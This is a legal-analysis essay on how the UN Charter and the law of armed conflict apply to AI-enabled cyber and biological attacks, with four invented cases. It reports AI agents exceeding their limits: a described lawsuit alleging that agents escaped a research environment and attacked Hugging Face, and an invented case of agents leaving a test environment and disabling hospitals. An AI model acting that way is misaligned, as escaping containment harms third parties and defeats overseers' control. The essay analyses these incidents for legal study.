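# AI-Enabled Catastrophic Attacks and the Law of Armed Conflict

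## The legal questions and the order in which to answer them

An AI-enabled catastrophic attack is a cyber or biological attack that kills many people or does damage on a national scale, with AI systems doing a substantial part of the work. International law has no separate code for such attacks, so a government that suffers or fears one must work from the general rules on violence between States, which fall into two bodies. The law on the use of force, often called *jus ad bellum*, governs when a State may resort to force. Its main text is the Charter of the United Nations. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. It rests on the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, later protocols to them, and custom.

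When ministers ask a single question, it often combines two legal questions, and answering one does not settle the other. "May we bomb the data centre that the attack came from?" is partly about whether the State may use force on another country's territory at all. It is also about whether that particular building is a lawful target, and how the strike would affect the people who depend on it.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

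The basic ban on force is in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter. It forbids Member States to threaten or use force against another State's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban covers threats, so an ultimatum to bomb a laboratory can breach it if the bombing itself would be unlawful. It binds only States, in their dealings with one another. A criminal gang or a software company cannot breach Article 2(4), however many people it kills, unless its conduct counts in law as the conduct of a State.

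Article 51 contains the exception that governments invoke most. It preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" on the condition that "an armed attack occurs" against a member State. Because the right can be collective, allies may join the defence. The defending State must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

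Most States and the International Court of Justice treat "armed attack" in the Article as a narrower term than "use of force", so in their view a State can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The Article also specifies that the victim must be a member State but doesn't specify who the attacker must be, which leaves room to argue that a group with no government behind it can commit an armed attack.

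The other clear exception is action that the Security Council authorises. Under Articles 39 to 42, the Council may act on any "threat to the peace". It may order measures short of force, such as cutting a country's economic relations or communications, or military action if it considers those measures inadequate. This is the only way the Charter allows force without an actual or imminent armed attack, so in principle it suits a danger that is still growing.

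The Security Council's voting rules make it much less useful than it looks. Nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can block the decision. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for enforcement, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. China and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, both hold permanent seats.

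### Why the same rules bind both sides

Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim alike. A State that began a war illegally has the same rights as its victim and the same duties to civilians and prisoners. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives three reasons for keeping this body of law separate from the law on the use of force. The logical reason is that wars between States nearly always begin with a breach of the UN Charter, so rules that lapsed after a breach would lapse just when people needed them. The humanitarian reason is that the people caught in a war did not cause it, and their protection should not depend on which government they live under. The practical reason, which may be the strongest, is that States at war never agree on who the aggressor is, so if the law protected only the innocent side, each side would deny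 that protection to the other.

A State can therefore comply with one body of law while breaching the other. A State acting in valid self-defence breaches the law of armed conflict if it deliberately destroys a working hospital, and a State that starts an illegal war breaches the Charter even if it attacks only lawful targets, such as barracks. Arguments under one body of law do not excuse a breach of the other, so a just cause does not widen the range of targets a State may attack.

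On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets aside the question of whether Iran had any right to use force against the Emirates, which it says "simply has no bearing" on the law of armed conflict, and judges the choice of target under that law alone.

*Can jus ad bellum override jus in bello?* (2009) reaffirms the separation between jus ad bellum and jus in bello. It rejects the view that a State may break the law of armed conflict to save itself in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is gravely threatened. *The equal application of the laws of war* dismisses a related proposal to give the more justified side greater rights in battle as "unsound in conception, impossible to implement effectively".

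Governments will still be tempted to claim that their survival overrides the law of armed conflict after an attack that kills thousands, or before a rival completes a system they think they could not withstand. But each government would be the judge of its own survival. Both sides could make the claim at once, and civilians on both sides would lose their protection in the wars where they needed it most.

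### Harm for the police and the courts

Most serious harm, including most harm that people do with AI, falls under neither body of law. The law of armed conflict applies only in an armed conflict, the tests for which come later, with the choice of a legal basis for a response. Diakonia's *Understanding international humanitarian law* places riots and other isolated, sporadic acts of violence within a State under human rights law instead. The Charter's ban on the use of force concerns relations between States. An extortion gang that locks up a hospital's records, a lone poisoner and a careless company are ordinarily matters for police, prosecutors, regulators and judges. A high death toll does not by itself change that, although it makes it harder to avoid asking whether either body of law applies.

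A lawsuit from November 2026 is a fair example of the ordinary route. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

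Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. No court has yet tested these allegations. The case matters here because of its forum. California sued in San Francisco Superior Court under its business and nuisance statutes, seeking an injunction and civil penalties.

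### What AI now adds to an attack

AI makes cyber attacks faster and cheaper, and it has begun to run some of them from start to finish. In November 2026, Google's analysts believed they had found an intrusion with no human involved at any stage (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Its apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, not infrastructure such as a power grid. This makes out of date the February finding of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long operations (TechInformed, *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). Ten days after the Google report, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency gave figures for five confirmed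 attacks with AI agents. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, without major disruption (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that their tools are, for now, easy to detect (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). AI's hacking ability is still improving. On 1 December the NCSC responded to news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November,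 though some of the growth may reflect greater attention because the tracker counts published reports. Much less is public about biological attacks. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons among the review's increasing and emerging concerns, but this is a judgement about risk and gives a lawyer little evidence of how much AI would really help an attacker.

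There is some dispute over whether any of this calls for new law. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop where some participants held that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, since the range of possible effects stays the same. Others replied that the technology moves quickly, that the number of attacks may exceed what States can handle, and that lawyers should revisit their conclusions as the technology develops. The published conclusions adopt the first view, finding no qualitative difference that would challenge the existing legal regimes.

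That seems right on the question of how grave an attack is, since a nine-day blackout does the same damage whether a person or a program chose each step. It seems less secure on who is responsible, because an attack that runs with no human at any stage is more novel than a faster attack, and the workshop met a year before Google reported one. In any case, governments should not wait for a treaty. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, considers broad treaty reform of the law of armed conflict unrealistic for now in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Liivoja expects the law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and the legal positions that States take publicly.

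### Four invented cases

The following four cases and States A, B and C are invented. Their facts and numbers stay the same throughout, so that readers can trace a change in the legal answer to a particular fact.

**Case 1 (invented).** State A's armed forces use AI agents to black out part of State B's electricity grid for nine days. Four hundred people die and losses reach $12 billion. State A is clearly responsible for the operation, because a State's armed forces act for the State. The harder question is whether an operation carried out entirely through code is an armed attack when it kills people indirectly, by causing other systems to fail.

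**Case 2 (invented).** A group of twelve people with no State backing runs an open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and use, on rented servers in State C. The group releases a pathogen in State B that kills 3,000 people and announces a second release. The harm is far greater than in Case 1, but no State carried out the attack. State C's only known connection to the attack is that the servers are on its territory.

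**Case 3 (invented).** Without being told to attack anything, AI agents leave a company's test environment in State C and disable hospitals in State B, killing sixty people. The closest real case is the Hugging Face incident, which involved a software platform instead of hospitals. The terms "attack" and "self-defence" fit badly because nobody intended the deaths, but State B urgently needs the agents to stop.

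**Case 4 (invented).** Observers think State A is six months from completing an AI system that State B fears would give State A military dominance. No attack has occurred. State A trains the system on a campus with ten halls, two of which its armed forces use. Ninety staff are on site at night. The campus also runs the emergency-call system for four million people, so most of the civilians a strike could endanger would be far from the explosion.

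### The decision sequence

A "no" to an early question changes what the adviser considers next. If State B concludes that the blackout in Case 1 falls short of an armed attack, it cannot rely on self-defence. The government then turns to the Security Council, to policing, or to countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to press the responsible State to stop.

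An early "yes" settles much less than ministers tend to hope. A State with a perfect claim of self-defence still has to show that the particular building is a lawful target and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. In Case 4 there is no event to classify and nobody to hold responsible for one, so the adviser goes almost directly to the question of force before an attack. The questions run in this order:

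1. If the event is a cyber attack, is it grave enough to be an armed attack?
2. If it is a biological attack, does it meet the same standard, and can anyone prove that it was deliberate?
3. Who is responsible: a State, an armed group, a company, or nobody who intended the harm?
4. Which legal basis fits the response: armed conflict, self-defence, countermeasures or policing?
5. If someone proposes to strike a data centre, what exactly would the proposal allow, and when?
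6. If no attack has happened yet, may the State use force first?
7. Is this particular data centre a military objective?
8. How much civilian harm would the strike do, and would other means do less?
9. What would the strike set off, and would other States regard it as legitimate?

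## Deciding whether a cyber attack made with AI is an armed attack

In Case 1, State B may use force in self-defence only if the nine-day blackout was an armed attack. The Charter does not define "armed attack", which is different from the narrower idea of an "attack" on a particular target during a war. Lawyers usually decide by looking at how large an operation was and what harm it did, which they call the "scale and effects" test. The choice of weapon makes no difference, so an operation carried out entirely with code can qualify. No court or treaty has set how many deaths, or how long a blackout, would be enough.

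### From Nicaragua to the Tallinn Manual

The test comes from a dispute over guerrilla warfare in Central America. In the early 1980s the United States trained, armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It also attacked Nicaraguan oil pipelines and port facilities. *Force by Other Means*, a law review article, recounts that Washington withdrew from the proceedings at the International Court of Justice but defended its actions as collective self-defence, accusing Nicaragua of supporting armed opposition in El Salvador. The court rejected that defence in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). It found that the United States had used force unlawfully, and that Nicaragua had committed no armed attack against the countries Washington claimed to be defending.

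The Court used scale and effects to separate "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. A raid by armed bands that a State sends across a border is an armed attack if the same raid by regular troops would have been one rather than a mere frontier incident. Supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack. A lawyer makes the same comparison for an unfamiliar operation by asking whether it would be an armed attack if soldiers had caused the same harm.

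Cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 raised legal questions that government lawyers could not readily answer. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn then assembled a group of experts led by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* came out in 2013, and his *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* replaced it in 2017. Neither manual binds any State, but many governments have drawn on them when setting out their own views.

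Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, describe how the experts reasoned. They started from the Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which applies the Charter's rules to any use of force, whatever the weapon. They then adopted the Court's scale and effects test for armed attacks and extended it to uses of force. Since every armed attack is also a use of force, they saw no reason to measure the two differently, though an armed attack must be graver. In their view, a cyber operation is at least a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

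The comparison is easy when code opens a dam or crashes an aircraft, but hard when it causes no physical damage. For the hard cases, the experts listed factors they expected governments to weigh. Severity is the only factor that can decide the question by itself. The others include how soon the harm appears, how directly the operation causes it, how deeply the operation penetrates the victim's systems, and whether the effects can be measured. Governments would also consider the operation's military character, the degree of State involvement, and whether the law normally permits that kind of pressure, as it does economic sanctions. A highly invasive operation that causes only inconvenience would probably not be a use of force.

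The experts offered these factors for uses of force and did not say whether they also applied to armed attacks. Norway, the United States and NATO have since applied such factors to both, and NATO's list includes whether the effects are reversible. The 55 members of the African Union take the "scale" half of the test to cover matters such as the duration of the attack and the nature and location of the targets, and the "effects" half to mean the extent of the damage.

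Schmitt and Pakkam report that no State has objected to the approach. Their survey is useful evidence, but Schmitt edited the manuals whose influence it traces, and different governments choose different factors from the list. Negotiators have also failed to agree on a common text. According to an August 2026 opinion article in The National, a UN working group that reported in July 2025 removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force, after some participants objected.

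### Where governments disagree

The United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack that can give rise to self-defence, with necessity and proportionality limiting the response. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other State that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations. Switzerland, Brazil, Germany, France and the African Union's members all follow the Court and reserve self-defence for the gravest uses of force. The advantage of the American view is that an aggressor cannot use even lesser force without risking a forcible reply. The disadvantage is that many more incidents could lawfully lead to war. It could also divide allies hit by the same operation, if American lawyers found a right of self-defence and a European partner's lawyers did not.

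A more common problem is that malicious code often stops a machine without damaging it. Several governments, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Singapore, treat loss of function as a kind of damage. Singapore says that a targeted operation causing a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure would be an armed attack. France accepts the principle but excludes operations whose effects are limited, reversible or not grave enough. The Netherlands has cautioned that there is no international consensus that an operation can be an armed attack if it causes no deaths, physical damage or destruction, however serious its other consequences. The strictest view, in The National's article, is that hacking into critical systems cannot justify a military response unless it causes destruction.

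The argument for counting loss of function is that a hospital without power is equally useless whether the attacker burned its substation or switched it off. But engineers can often restore an undamaged system, sometimes within hours. France's qualification deals with this sensibly, and it makes the length of an outage one of the most important facts for a government to record.

Governments are more divided over purely economic harm. When States adopted the Charter, they understood the ban on force to exclude economic measures. France is the only State that has said unambiguously that economic damage alone can make a cyber operation an armed attack, if the damage is considerable enough. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands accept only that severe economic harm may amount to a use of force. Finland has said that whether such harm can amount to an armed attack needs more thought. The Israeli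 scholar Yoram Dinstein doubted that purely financial losses would qualify, but thought the case would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure nearly collapsed.

Schmitt and Pakkam add that officials from other States have shared France's concern in private conversations. Nobody outside those conversations can check how many officials shared it or which States they represent, and a government can't cite the conversations to the Security Council. For now, a legal adviser should treat the French position as a minority view.

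The last dispute is whether smaller attacks can together count as an armed attack. Suppose State A's agents had caused the 400 deaths in Case 1 through 400 separate intrusions into clinics, each killing one person. No single intrusion would look like an armed attack. The Tallinn experts would treat them as a single armed attack if they were related, came from the same originator or from several acting in concert, and together had the necessary scale and effects. France and Singapore agree, and the NATO allies declared in 2023 that a cumulative set of malicious cyber activities could reach the level of an armed attack.

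The National's article objects that no court has endorsed this view in the cyber context and that it would give States an excuse for retaliation. The worry is reasonable because a government with a long enough list of grievances could always reach the threshold. But if attacks could never be counted together, an attacker would benefit from splitting a mass-casualty attack into smaller ones, which AI agents make easier by running many intrusions at once. Requiring the attacks to have a common originator is the better safeguard, provided that the victim State has to prove it.

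### Stuxnet, the standard test

Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at an Iranian nuclear site. It is the usual test case for theories of cyber force because it caused physical destruction through code alone, at a well-defended facility, without any reported deaths.

Stuxnet seems easy to classify as a use of force, because few lawyers would hesitate if saboteurs had wrecked the same centrifuges with explosives. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen note that many people argue it was one. They add that no State has made that claim, so Iran has not either. Yet Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage can be a use of force, and that the ban on the use of force protects vital national infrastructure.

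It is less clear whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack, because it struck a narrow target and killed nobody. The National's article classifies it as one, along with the 2015 cyber attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine. Martynova (2025), in *Article 51 and cyberspace*, writes that no cyber operation has yet qualified as an armed attack, because none has been intense enough. The newspaper article gives an opinion on how lawyers should classify these events, while Martynova describes how they have been treated so far.

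This silence matters because States make customary law through what they do and what they say the law requires. They have published many statements about hypothetical attacks on power plants and air traffic control systems, but have not applied their tests to the best-known real case. The reasons may be political. A victim that declares an armed attack admits that its defences failed and invites demands for retaliation, and other States may want to keep the option of similar operations. The silence would leave State B with little precedent for its claim in Case 1. State B would also have to prove that an armed attack occurred because, as Martynova points out, the burden of proof falls on the State that relies on self-defence.

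### Whether AI makes an attack graver

In the collection *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (International Law Studies, 2026), Katie Johnston argues that the use of AI cannot by itself make an operation more or less likely to be an armed attack. Johnston describes AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of supplying reasons to the people who decide. The law on the use of force does not regulate how a State reaches that decision, and the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine started the operation, or whether either was mistaken. Johnston accepts that AI raises questions about imminence and attribution but would leave attribution to the general rules on that subject.

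This is persuasive as an account of the law. AI may let an attacker hit more targets in a night and keep them out of service for longer, so more operations may cross the threshold for an armed attack. But they would cross it because they did more harm, and a lawyer would measure that harm the same way as in an attack made without AI.

Several governments consider intent when deciding whether a cyber operation is an armed attack. The United States lists the intent of the actor as a factor, and France refers to an operation's "actual or intended effects". AI agents make intent harder to use as evidence. If an officer tells an agent to disrupt a network and the agent picks the one that supplies hospitals, the officer's state of mind reveals little about why the agent chose that network. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026)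 argues that this opacity strengthens an existing trend towards judging operations by their effects, their causes and what a State could reasonably foresee.

### Whether the attacker must have meant it

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) disagrees with the view, held by most writers who have considered the question, that a State breaches the ban on force only if it acts intentionally. The paper covers whether an operation is unlawful force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, not whether it is grave enough to justify self-defence. It is still relevant here because an operation that is not a use of force cannot be an armed attack.

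Buchan separates three versions of the intent requirement. The strictest is specific intent, under which a State must hit the target it meant to hit. Under hostile intent, the State need only have meant to use force against the country it hit, even if it struck the wrong building. Under general intent, it need only have meant to use force against somebody. Suppose the agents in Case 1 had spread from State B's grid to the grid of a neighbour that State A had no quarrel with. A lawyer who requires only general intent would find a breach against the neighbour, but one who requires hostile intent would not.

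Supporters of a hostile intent requirement often cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, when the pilots relied on outdated maps. China protested strongly but did not specifically allege a breach of the ban on force. Supporters infer that China saw no breach because the United States had not meant to attack it. Buchan replies that China accused the United States of having "attacked" the embassy and called this a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter.

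Neither reading is conclusive, since both depend on guessing why diplomats left certain words out. Buchan has better evidence in governments' statements about cyber operations. None of the published positions requires intention or negligence, and Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". Buchan also makes the practical argument that if intent were necessary, a State whose AI system malfunctioned and killed people abroad would not have breached the ban, and victims would have to prove what a government intended.

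The point is less certain for armed attacks. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice noted that there was no evidence that certain mines had been aimed specifically at the United States. Some lawyers take this to mean that an armed attack must be aimed at the State that claims self-defence. Case 1 would meet that requirement, because State A meant to black out State B. But the neighbour whose grid failed by accident could not claim to be the victim of an armed attack.

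### What the operation must have caused

If intention is unnecessary, causation must be the main limit on State responsibility. Buchan divides it into two steps. Factual causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened "but for" the State's conduct. Legal causation depends on whether the link between the conduct and the harm is close enough to make it fair to hold the State responsible.

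The "but for" test works badly when several attackers each do enough to cause the harm on their own. If State A and another State had independently disabled the same part of the grid on the same night, each could say that the lights would have gone out anyway. Some scholars propose a different test for this situation, which an act meets if it was a necessary part of at least one set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Buchan finds little sign that international courts have adopted it. Cheap AI attacks could make such overlaps more common, so governments have some reason to settle which test applies.

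Governments use at least three standards for legal causation. Norway looks at how directly the operation caused the harm. The United States asks whether the operation "proximately" resulted in the harm, which is looser but vague. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union refer to effects that a State expected or could reasonably have expected. Buchan prefers this last standard because a State can apply it before acting and it covers harm that spreads through connected systems. For example, ransomware attackers who want money may cause patients to die by locking a hospital out of its records. A strict test of directness might exclude those deaths, even though a reasonable State would have expected them.

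The standard is demanding when applied to AI. Buchan argues that a State that releases a system without adequate training and testing can foresee almost anything the system then does. A State would also be responsible for a Stuxnet-type program that escaped because a technician at the target facility accidentally let it onto the internet, since covert programs are known to spread. A State would not be responsible if an outsider used highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference to turn a well-tested system against the wrong target.

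Buchan also considers software that a State has programmed only to copy data but that deletes files or shuts down networks on its own. Buchan thought that technology had not reached this stage. California's complaint against OpenAI, which alleges that agents escaped a research environment and attacked another company, suggests that this is no longer true. Each public incident of this kind makes the next one easier to foresee, so States will find it harder to plead an unforeseeable accident. Critics of the foreseeability test object that it can lead to unlimited liability because people can foresee almost anything. Buchan answers that the test depends on what a reasonable State would have expected. That standard may now protect States less when they use AI agents, because a reasonable State knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

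### Case 1 and two variations

In Case 1 as it stands, State B should first separate deaths that the blackout caused from those that would have happened anyway, for example by comparing hospital and mortality records with those of a normal period. If 400 deaths are still attributable to the blackout, factual causation is satisfied. Legal causation should be too, since anyone planning a nine-day blackout would expect it to kill people who depend on medical equipment, heating or clean water. The Tallinn experts also applied reasonable foreseeability to armed attacks, so the deaths count toward that higher threshold.

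State B has a sound claim that the cyber operation was an armed attack, and the part played by AI agents does not affect that claim. If State A had bombed the substations and caused the same blackout and deaths, State B would plainly have suffered an armed attack. The length of the outage, the nature of the target and the involvement of State A's military all support the same conclusion for the cyber operation. So does France's reference to substantial loss of life, and under the American view any use of force would be enough. The best counter-argument is that the code killed nobody directly, but it would be odd to count deaths from a bombed power station and ignore deaths from one disabled by code for just as long.

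Now suppose that nobody died, but the blackout still lasted nine days and cost $12 billion. Whether it was an armed attack would then be disputed, where before the answer was a fairly confident yes. State B could rely on the governments that take a long loss of function into account, and on France's view of economic damage. An American lawyer would first have to decide whether the blackout was even a use of force, because the United States emphasises death, injury and significant destruction. Many other States have taken no clear position. State B could credibly call the operation an unlawful use of force, but replying with missiles would carry a serious legal risk.

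The claim would be weaker still if the power had stayed on and the $12 billion had disappeared from State B's banks. Only France's published position would then clearly support it, and its strength would depend largely on the size of State B's economy. The loss would be 0.4 percent of a $3 trillion economy but 60 percent of a $20 billion one, and only the smaller country could plausibly argue that its economy was close to collapse.

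In the other variation, the 400 deaths all occurred in hospitals whose backup generators failed. The deaths still satisfy the "but for" test, because the hospitals would not have needed the generators without the blackout. A lawyer who insists on directness might exclude them, since a second failure came between the code and the deaths. Under the standard of reasonable expectation, the answer depends on why the generators failed. If they ran out of fuel, the deaths would count, because a reasonable State would expect that to happen at some hospitals during a nine-day blackout. The operation would then remain an armed attack.

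The result would probably be different if the generators had plenty of fuel but shared a hidden manufacturing defect that State A had no reason to suspect. Even if the same 400 people died, their deaths would be too unexpected to count against State A. State B would have only the disputed claim based on the blackout and the $12 billion.

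## Deciding whether a biological attack made with AI is an armed attack

In Case 2, twelve people released a pathogen in State B, and it has killed 3,000 people. Few governments would dispute that this is grave enough to be an armed attack, since a massacre of 3,000 people by soldiers would plainly be one. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the Charter's provisions on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

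A few biological attacks may still not be grave enough to count as armed attacks. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a plant pest over Cuban territory. Even if Cuba had proved this conclusively, it would have faced the dispute over whether economic harm alone can be an armed attack.

When a disease kills thousands, the harder task for State B is to prove that somebody released the pathogen on purpose, because disease also spreads without an attacker. It will have little evidence when ministers most want an answer, since people fall ill days or weeks after exposure and laboratory work takes even longer.

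### Telling an attack from an outbreak

An outbreak may be natural, accidental or deliberate, and most are natural. In testimony to a United States Senate committee, Koblentz (2024) estimated that diseases passed from animals cause 75 percent of human outbreaks. Koblentz also warned that research accidents were becoming more likely, partly because more countries were opening high-security laboratories.

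Finding the pathogen at the scene does little to prove an attack, because bacteria, viruses and toxins occur in nature. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, contrast this with chemical weapons, where investigators mainly need to confirm that the chemical is present. Even signs of genetic engineering don't prove an attack, because laboratories modify pathogens for legitimate medical research and one could have escaped. If a pathogen designed with AI were unlike anything in nature, State B could virtually rule out a natural origin, but it would still have to rule out an accident.

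An AI-assisted attack may not involve a new pathogen. In December 2024, Jakob and colleagues expected groups without State backing to use existing pathogens and older techniques, because few States had the most advanced capabilities. AI may since have given such groups more options. But if the group in Case 2 used AI mainly for advice on a known disease, it would be harder to prove that the outbreak was an attack, because it could still have had a natural cause.

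The difference between an accidental leak and a deliberate release matters in law as well as in science. Lawyers disagree about whether a State must intend to use force, but both sides assume that somebody carried out an operation. In an ordinary laboratory leak, nobody has used a weapon against anyone. A State whose secret weapons laboratory leaked would have broken the ban on possessing biological weapons, but it would be hard to call the leak an armed attack.

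Investigators look for unusual patterns that may suggest a deliberate outbreak. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including early cases in widely separated places with nearly identical strains, unusually high death rates, and a disease that is out of place or out of season. Each could have an innocent cause, so they are stronger evidence together. Evidence from outside the laboratory can be more telling. For example, German authorities stopped a suspected plot in Cologne to use the toxin ricin partly because an online order had alerted them.

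Suspicions of a biological attack are often wrong, especially near a war. When Legionnaires' disease broke out in 2023 in a Polish city that served as a hub for aid to Ukraine, some people suspected sabotage, but local health agencies traced it to a natural source. In a more worrying case from the Cold War, the United States accused the Lao and Vietnamese militaries of attacking the Hmong people with toxins known as "yellow rain". UN experts could not visit the sites because the accused governments refused to cooperate, and the experts reached no firm conclusion. Independent scientists later found that the incidents probably had a natural cause, so a State that had used force because of those reports would probably have been responding to an attack that never happened.

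### What the treaties and the Security Council can establish

The 1925 Geneva Protocol and customary law both ban the use of biological weapons in war. The Protocol has no procedure for investigating an alleged breach. It also applies poorly to Case 2, where the group struck in peacetime and acted for no State.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had 187 parties by November 2024. Article I bans them from ever making, storing or obtaining biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the type and the quantity. The Convention does not mention the use of these agents, but the parties have repeatedly affirmed that Article I effectively prohibits it. A State can therefore breach the Convention without attacking anyone, and proof of an illegal stockpile does not by itself give other States a right of self-defence.

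A state party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can first ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, and Russia did in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes. Neither meeting reached a conclusion, because that required consensus among all participants, including the accuser and the accused.

Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council. Only Russia has used it to seek an investigation, which it did a month after its consultations failed. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of inquiry, and What's In Blue's *Ukraine* (2022) noted that this would have been the first Council-mandated investigation of alleged breaches of the Convention. Lederer's *UN Security Council rejects Russian call for biological weapons probe* reports that only Russia and China voted for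 the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

Russia had no credible evidence, so the vote is a poor guide to how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint. It does show that little in the procedure stops the parties from voting on their own dispute. A State might argue that an inquiry is a form of peaceful settlement, in which case the Charter requires the parties to abstain, but neither Russia nor the United States abstained.

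Article VII concerns help for the victim, which could include detecting and diagnosing the disease. The Council must first find a violation of the Convention, so a permanent member can block this route too. State B would have a further difficulty, because the Convention's obligations fall on States and a release by twelve people whom no State supported may not count as a violation. Neither Article VI nor Article VII sets a deadline for the Council to act.

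Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, deals more directly with such groups. It treats the proliferation of biological weapons as a threat to international peace and security and requires States to outlaw their manufacture and acquisition by non-State actors. State B could use it to ask whether State C had the required laws, but the resolution provides no means of finding out how an outbreak began.

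### The Secretary-General's investigation

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is the only international means of investigating alleged biological attacks, according to *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The General Assembly established it in 1987, after reports of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War. The Secretary-General can start an investigation without asking the Security Council, so no permanent member can veto it.

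The UN's *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989) contains the guidelines for investigating an alleged attack. Any UN member may report one, with supporting evidence. The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours, if possible, whether to send a team, and the team should leave within another 48 hours. The UN meanwhile arranges access with the government concerned. On site, the investigators take samples, examine patients and medical records, and interview witnesses. Two laboratories test the samples alongside clean ones without knowing which are which, and a third can test them if the results conflict or are inconclusive. The team reports to the Secretary-General, who informs all UN members.

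The team must report any information it finds about where the weapon came from. According to Jakob and colleagues, the terms of each mission determine whether the team also tries to identify the attackers.

The real timetable can be much slower. In Syria in 2013, five months passed between the start of the process and the dispatch of a team. The UN needs a government's consent to enter its territory, and even that may not be enough. In the Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations*, participants recalled that lower-level authorities often failed to cooperate after their leaders had agreed to a mission. Access should be easier in State B, which would be inviting the investigators, but the team would need State C's agreement to examine the servers.

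The mechanism has also never been used to investigate an alleged biological attack. Secretaries-General have activated it three times since 1987, for Mozambique, Azerbaijan and Syria, each time over chemical weapons. The best evidence of its readiness is a ten-day exercise in Berlin in 2022, in which nineteen experts from 16 countries investigated an imaginary outbreak of drug-resistant plague among refugees. In the scenario, the host country blamed the outbreak on a hostile neighbour. Brackmann and colleagues conclude that the exercise showed the mechanism was ready for use, though all of them had helped organise or evaluate it.

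UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) reports 649 experts available for missions in July 2026, along with 139 advisers and 102 laboratories. Governments nominated these people and laboratories, but the UN has no standing team.

AI could help investigators sort through trade records and other public data, but relying on it for the central scientific finding is riskier. Laboratories that prepare for these missions have already worried that automated tests are a "black box" to outsiders, and an accused government would use that to dispute the finding.

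### The missing verification system

The Convention has no system for checking whether its parties comply. States began negotiating one in 1994, but the talks collapsed in 2001, and states did not seriously discuss the subject again in official meetings until 2022. The parties are supposed to exchange information on matters such as high-risk research and biodefence sites. Only 111 of them, or 59 percent, did so in 2024, and they have no collective procedure for checking what is submitted.

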